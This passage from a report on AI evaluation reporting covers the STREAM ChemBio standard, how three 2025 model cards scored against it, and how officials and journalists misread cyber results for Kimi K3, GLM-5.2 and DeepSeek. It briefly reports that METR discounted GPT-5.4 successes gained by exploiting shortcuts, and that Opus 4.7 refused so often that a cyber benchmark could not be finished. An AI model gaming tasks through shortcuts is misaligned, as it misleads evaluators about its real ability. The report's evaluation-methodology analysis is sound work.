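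A model's score can depend on its token budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test on cyber ranges in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Evaluators should describe such a score as what the model achieved with that budget, not as the limit of its ability.

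Evaluators often adjust prompts or scoring rules as they go, for example to reduce refusals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises them in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. Without this record, readers can't tell whether one model received more help than another.

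### STREAM, item by item

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a much more detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 items in six parts.

| Item | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| **1. Threat relevance** | |
| 1.i | The capability and the threat that the test is relevant to |
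| 1.ii | The results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability |
| 1.iii | An example question and answer |
| **2. Test construction and scoring** | |
| 2.i | The number of questions |
| 2.ii | The type of question and the scoring method |
| 2.iii | How the test's designers wrote and checked the grading criteria |
| 2.iv-a | If people graded the answers: who they were |
| 2.iv-b | How they graded |
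| 2.iv-c | How far they agreed |
| 2.v-a | If a model graded the answers: which model, and any changes to it |
| 2.v-b | How it graded |
| 2.v-c | Whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models |
| **3. Elicitation** | |
| 3.i | The exact model version |
| 3.ii | The safeguards in place, and any changes made to suit the test |
| 3.iii | The elicitation methods, in enough detail |
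| **4. Model performance** | |
| 4.i | Representative statistics, such as the mean and maximum |
| 4.ii | The uncertainty and the number of runs |
| 4.iii | Results under other test conditions |
| **5. Baseline** | |
| 5.i-a | If there is a human baseline: who took part and how the evaluator recruited them |
| 5.i-b | Their scores, and how their test differed from the model's |
| 5.i-c | How the evaluator drew out their best performance |
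| 5.ii-a | If there is no human baseline: why one would be unsuitable or impractical |
| 5.ii-b | Another point of comparison |
| **6. Interpretation** | |
| 6.i | A conclusion about capability or risk, tied to the evidence |
| 6.ii | The results that would have proved the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered them in advance |
| 6.iii | Predictions about performance in the near future |
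| 6.iv | The time allowed for interpreting results before deployment |
| 6.v | Notable disagreements about what the results mean |

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each item. To earn half a point for item 1.i, for example, it must name the capability, the type of attacker and the route to harm. To earn the full point, it must also justify using this test to measure the capability and note any major limits.

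Item 1.ii connects a score to a decision. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, science students with no specialist training score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting ability, because the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. For the same reason, a higher score is only weak evidence of that ability, so further tests are needed. A developer that published only "pass" or "fail" would hide this difference in the strength of the evidence.

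The standard allows developers to black out the dangerous parts of an example question. They can also leave out other sensitive details without losing credit if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

All the information has to be in one document, because readers can easily miss evidence that is spread across several places. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores but the developer's report omits them, the developer gets no credit for them.

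STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test if the report gave outsiders enough information to spot the flaws, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. The first version doesn't fully cover expert probing or uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues expect extending it to cyber and AI research to be fairly simple.

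### What three developers reported in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. The totals in the table count the items that a report met at least partly. They vary because not every item applies to every test.

| Report | Items met | Included | Left out |
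|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human scores on a virology test; a clear account of why it made a protocol test open-ended | Confidence intervals on the virology test; the effect of using an easier form of it |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human scores on the virology test; thresholds for individual tests | Confidence intervals on the virology test; an example from a private test of bioweapons knowledge |
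| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Confidence intervals on the virology test; comparisons with earlier Gemini models | Human expert scores |

Some of these omissions changed what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models, but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder form of the test.

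In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, so o3 seemed to be no improvement. OpenAI had asked the models to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published this recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But the case shows why a report should state a test's format and how it might affect the result.

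None of the three reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of which specific results would have overturned the developer's conclusions. But 16 of the 23 items in the overall comparison were partly or fully met by at least one report, so the developers could have improved their reports considerably by copying one another.

The grading involved judgement. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and all three authors settled disagreements and sent the assessments to the companies for comment. But all three had helped to write STREAM, and the companies had published the reports before it existed.

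The 2026 GPT-6 Astra card does better on at least one point. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI set indicative thresholds for its tests internally, and they suggested that it share them more publicly. The Astra card gives them beside its main biology results. To find out whether the 2026 cards are better overall, someone would have to grade them on all the STREAM items.

Reporting across the wider field still has large gaps. In their June 2026 audit of public results, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the model and benchmark results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both developers and outsiders had reported results, developers supplied 0.0% of these settings and outsiders 16.6%. The audit covers many kinds of benchmark and includes older models, so it doesn't show whether the latest biology reports have improved.

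### Newer proposals for shared formats

OpenAI's guidance asks evaluators to begin with the kind of claim they want to make. It distinguishes three claims, each of which needs a different set-up:

- **A model can do a task.** The evaluator uses the strongest tools and budget that a capable user might reasonably have.
- **One model is better than another.** The evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and chooses the scaffold or set of scaffolds in advance.
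- **Safeguards can withstand an attack.** The evaluator uses the strongest credible attack for the chosen type of attacker.

This would prevent a common mistake in mixed reporting, where a developer presents a score from a standard comparison as the most a model can do. The guidance also asks evaluators to check for problems that distort scores. For example, the evaluation group METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR discounted successes in which the model had exploited shortcuts, the estimate fell to about six hours.

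OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. It asks evaluators to run them at least once through Codex, its coding agent, which makes sense because many users do too. It also suggests Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. That could favour OpenAI's models if they work better with Codex than rival models do, so an evaluator should repeat the comparison with a different scaffold.

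The Evaluation Cards format proposed by Reuel and colleagues is more useful for tracing a score to its source. It records the benchmark family, any combined index, the individual benchmark, the part of it used and the scoring rule. For GLM-5.2's 91.4% in science, these might be the GPQA family, CAISI's overall score, the GPQA benchmark, its Diamond subset and percentage correct. A reader could then see that the result also feeds into the overall score. The format builds its records automatically from existing sources, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. It flags missing settings but can't recover details that nobody published.

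In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released draft guidance called AI 800-2, introducing it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators measure uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual tasks, and qualify their claims. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

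The Princeton researchers want reports to show how results vary when a model repeats the same task. Suppose one model always solves the same 70% of tasks, while another has a 70% chance of solving any given task. Both score 70% on a single run. With three attempts at each task, the first still solves 70% but the second solves about 97%, which makes it much more useful to an attacker who can keep trying. A domain report that gives only an average would not show this difference.

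CAISI's follow-up, NIST AI 800-3, uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks to illustrate a statistical method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST has also drafted guidance on uplift evaluations, which STREAM doesn't fully cover, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests sharing sensitive results at different levels of detail with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which the STREAM checklist doesn't require.

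The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* uses similar levels but restricts fully specified threats and detailed methods to trusted networks. STREAM asks developers to publish some of this information. A developer can largely satisfy both by publishing the type of attacker and the skill tested, and giving the full scenario and methods to an independent reviewer who confirms that they support the conclusion.

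### A mixed paragraph, rewritten

Suppose a developer publishes this paragraph about an invented model, Heron 2:

> Heron 2 is our most capable model, scoring 12% higher than Heron 1 across coding, science and security. It matches expert biologists, and we found in testing that its risks remain well controlled.

The 12% comes from a plain average of ten tests.

| Tests | Heron 1 (%) | Heron 2 (%) |
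|---|---|---|
| Eight general tests (average) | 55 | 57 |
| Finding software flaws | 40 | 46 |
| Exploiting software flaws | 20 | 58 |
| All ten tests (average) | 50 | 56 |

The exploit test alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain. The claim about biologists comes from a multiple-choice test, and "well controlled" refers to how often the model refuses harmful cyber requests. A clearer version would read:

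> **General ability.** Heron 2 averages 57% on eight tests of coding, mathematics, science and office work, compared with 55% for Heron 1. This score excludes the cyber and biology risk tests. **Cyber.** Heron 2 is much better than Heron 1 at exploiting known software flaws, a skill that could help criminals attack unpatched systems. With its filters off and two million tokens per task, the release version succeeded on 58 of 100 tasks (95% interval: 48–68%). Heron 1 succeeded on 20 with the same settings. Heron 2 found flaws in 46 of 100 programs and Heron 1 in 40, a difference that may be due to chance. Before testing, the company decided to restrict access if the exploit score reached 50%, and it has now restricted access. It has withheld the exploit tasks, but a government institute has reviewed them. **Biology.** The company can't rule out that Heron 2 would help a novice with dangerous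 laboratory work. With its filters off and one attempt per question, the release version answered 66 of 120 multiple-choice troubleshooting questions correctly (55%; 95% interval: 46–64%). Specialists averaged 54% on the same questions. The company had decided in advance that only a score below 40% would rule out useful help, so it has kept its strictest biology filters on. It has withheld the questions, but the same institute has reviewed them. The test didn't measure whether the model could guide a real experiment. **Safeguards.** With its public filters on, the release version refused 194 of 200 harmful cyber requests (97%; 95% interval: 94–99%). The company has not tested refusals in biology or resistance to expert jailbreaks.

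## How officials, journalists and the public read the results

Most people learn about an evaluation from a headline, a speech or a social media post. These may leave out the domain, settings or models a result covers, even when evaluators report each domain separately. This happened in 2026 to prominent results on Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Two opposite conclusions about Kimi K3

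Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, warned that the United States could lose the AI race. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he pointed out that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top the Frontend Code Arena. This leaderboard ranks models by blind comparisons of front-end code, which controls what users see on a website or app. He added that Kimi K3 was at or near the frontier on other benchmarks.

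About a week later, Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead. His new evidence was the joint cyber assessment by UK AISI and CAISI. A Ukrainian news story, InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), reports that he was supporting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had cited the same assessment.

The two institutes had described their tests as preliminary and limited to cyber capabilities, and had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards. Sacks's post, as InternetUA quotes it, mentions none of this, so it presents a result about exploits and network attacks as a claim about American models in general.

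Sacks was right that American models were ahead, since two of them also beat Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's general index. But anyone who judged the size of the lead from the cyber tests would probably have overestimated it. Kimi K3 scored less than half what the leading US models did on exploit development, yet it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks Moonshot published.

Sacks drew the same policy lesson both times, arguing in his first post in July that regulation would lose the race and in the later one that light regulation was winning it. Clearer reporting can prevent honest mistakes, but it will have little effect on a reader who would reach the same conclusion from either score.

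Critics of the administration used a different part of the same assessment. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. He left out the finding that Kimi K3 was much worse at developing exploits than the leading US models.

### A headline without the word "cyber"

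In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) summarised AISI's analysis of open-weight models. The article stops mentioning the domain, then mentions it again within a few lines.

| Text | Claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's analysis | In cyber, two open-weight models perform like closed models released 4–7 months earlier | |
| Semafor's headline | Open-weight models are catching up to the frontier | The domain and the lag are gone |
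| First sentence | The leading open-weight models are closing the gap in cyber | The domain is back |
| Second sentence | The best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones | The lag is back, but the domain is gone again |
| A later sentence | People can remove the guardrails, which makes cyber and biological capabilities more accessible | Biology has appeared, though AISI's analysis did not cover it |

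AISI had warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. Open-weight models might also have been catching up more generally, but Epoch AI's estimates of their general lag did not show this.

A headline can name the domain, as The Decoder's did for the same analysis: *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But it omits the type of task. Four months is the lag on AISI's short tasks, while the lag on its simulated networks was nearly seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, so four months is a defensible choice. It is also the safer figure for network defenders to plan around, since a shorter lag gives them less time to prepare.

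A headline can also be about the right domain and still overstate the result. A ChinaTechNews.com story about GLM-5.2 was titled *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), but the researchers it cites had said that the model was on par with Anthropic's Mythos only "in some bug-finding scenarios". On CAISI's exploit test, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

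eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* draws this distinction. It treats the public results as good evidence that GLM-5.2 can help to analyse software flaws, but not as proof that it matches Mythos at creating exploits or carrying out whole attacks. It also reports a test by the company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security puzzles. A version of Claude Opus connected to Graphistry's own software solved 35, so some of the gap may come from the software around the model.

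### From DeepSeek V4 Pro to all of Chinese AI

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) used that estimate to describe how far behind China had seemed, and suggested that Kimi K3 had removed this "cushion" much faster than expected.

CAISI wrote that the US frontier tends to lead the Chinese frontier by roughly eight months. It was generalizing to China's frontier from V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. That generalization is reasonable if no untested Chinese model was better. The estimate covers only publicly released models, so it doesn't show how far apart the two countries' unreleased models were.

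The comparison with Kimi K3 is much weaker. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag from 16 benchmarks, while Axios judged Kimi K3 mainly by its Arena leaderboard rankings, so some of the apparent progress may come from the change of tests. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, also on a broad suite, it found a lag of about six months.

Others could object that eight months overstates the gap, since DeepSeek's own tests and Artificial Analysis's index both put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its evaluation suite in advance, kept token budgets and scaffolds consistent across models, and ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings.

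Any estimate of the lag in months also leaves out cost. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model that met its criteria for similar performance and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. A business choosing between the two would probably care more about cost than about the lag.

### Four misreadings

The errors in these and similar accounts fall into four groups, which mislead in different directions.

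| Evidence | What the reader concludes from it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Domain score | General ability | Overstates ability if the domain is one of the model's strengths, and understates it if the domain is a weakness |
| General score | Risk | Hides dangerous specialised skills and weak safeguards, or exaggerates the risk from a model that lacks those skills |
| Gain in capability | Gain in safety | Understates the risk of misuse |
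| Safeguard result | Capability | Makes a model that refuses look weak and a model that complies look skilled |

**General scores and risk.** Khanna's letter says some experts believe China is only three to six months behind in frontier AI, then asks how the Commerce Department will reduce the national security risks. The lag does little to answer that question because it doesn't measure safeguards or how well a model can spread propaganda, one of Khanna's main concerns. He also asks whether CAISI will test for propaganda directly, which would be far more informative.

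The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) separated general ability from risk more carefully in a joint report with the select committee on China. The two chairmen wrote that Chinese models could no longer be considered "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding, evidently that of Fasano and colleagues, that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. They noted that the model's weights were public and that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars.

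This is good evidence that the risk has grown, since models several months behind the frontier can now do serious harm. It is weak evidence that the lag has shrunk, because the chairmen's own example is a gap of about five months, and Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

**Capability and safety.** Ren and colleagues showed how developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. Lutnick made a related mistake in October 2025 by treating poor capability results as evidence of danger. After CAISI compared DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, he said that DeepSeek lagged far behind, "especially in cyber and software engineering", and that these weaknesses showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*).

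Poor software engineering could harm a company that relied on the model to write its code. But low cyber scores don't make a model dangerous, because a model that is bad at cyberattacks is less useful to an attacker. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its strong cyber ability. The security shortcomings that CAISI reported separately would have supported Lutnick's case better. His statement was also broader than the tests, which did not include DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2.

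The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. However, Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. An evaluator who counted those refusals as failures could rank Opus 4.7 below a less capable model. Similarly, GLM-5.2's lack of refusals doesn't show that it did the tasks well.

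The Next Web shortens "cyber and bio tasks" to "capability" in its headline, but still distinguishes capability from safety. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI makes the same distinction in the article, saying that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk."

Favorable safeguard results need similar care. In its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI lists the model's resistance to jailbreaks beside a warning that people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards. Placing them together makes it harder to quote the result without noticing the warning.

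### How well readers understand scores

These cases come from a handful of articles and political statements, so they illustrate the errors but can't show how common they are. They also don't show what readers believed afterwards. Someone who saw Semafor's headline may have read on and learned that the analysis was about cyber.

Specialist journalists can misunderstand the numbers too. The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 correctly specifies cyber exploits in its headline. But a 400-point increase on CAISI's scale means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, and the article describes it as a tenfold increase in the probability. If a model solves a task half the time, multiplying the odds by ten raises its chance of success to 91%, while multiplying the probability by ten is impossible. Evaluators could prevent this mistake by putting such an example in the chart's caption.

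To measure these misunderstandings, researchers could randomly show people one of two headlines about the same result, one that names the domain and one that doesn't, and ask how they expect the model to perform on an untested skill. If 40% of one group and 50% of the other answered correctly, the researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many people is easy among the public but hard among senior officials. Researchers could draw on studies of how people read composite indices and risk figures in other fields to choose which wordings to try, although those findings might not carry over to a measure as unusual as a lag in months.

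### The argument for one headline number

Supporters of a single number can argue that people will settle on one anyway, and often a poor one. Sacks, for example, suggested that revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic was the best indicator of who was leading. A score with published tests and error bars is much better evidence of ability than revenue. One number is also easier to remember and to follow from year to year than a table of results. In its press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government made a similar case for measurement, promoting AISI's trends report as putting "hard numbers" behind a debate often driven by speculation.

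These are good reasons to publish a clear number, but evaluators can do so without merging the domains. Barry's title, "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", gives the lag as a range and names the domain in nine words.

An overall performance figure is much less useful if readers don't know which tests it comes from. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models has fallen to around 3 percent. Even if such a figure is accurate, a security official can learn almost nothing from it about cyber capabilities, since GLM-5.2 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions but was far behind on exploit development.

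Evaluators who want a general headline can include the domain where the model's result differs most from its overall result. For Kimi K3, the headline might be "close to the frontier overall, but far behind at developing exploits". That is short enough for a journalist to copy, and it would have made both of Sacks's conclusions harder to draw.

The case for a single risk number is weaker, because an improvement in one domain could cancel out a dangerous change in another. A developer that needs a short summary of risk can give the rating for each domain, such as "Critical in cyber, High in biology" for GPT-6 Astra, so that readers can see which protections to ask about.
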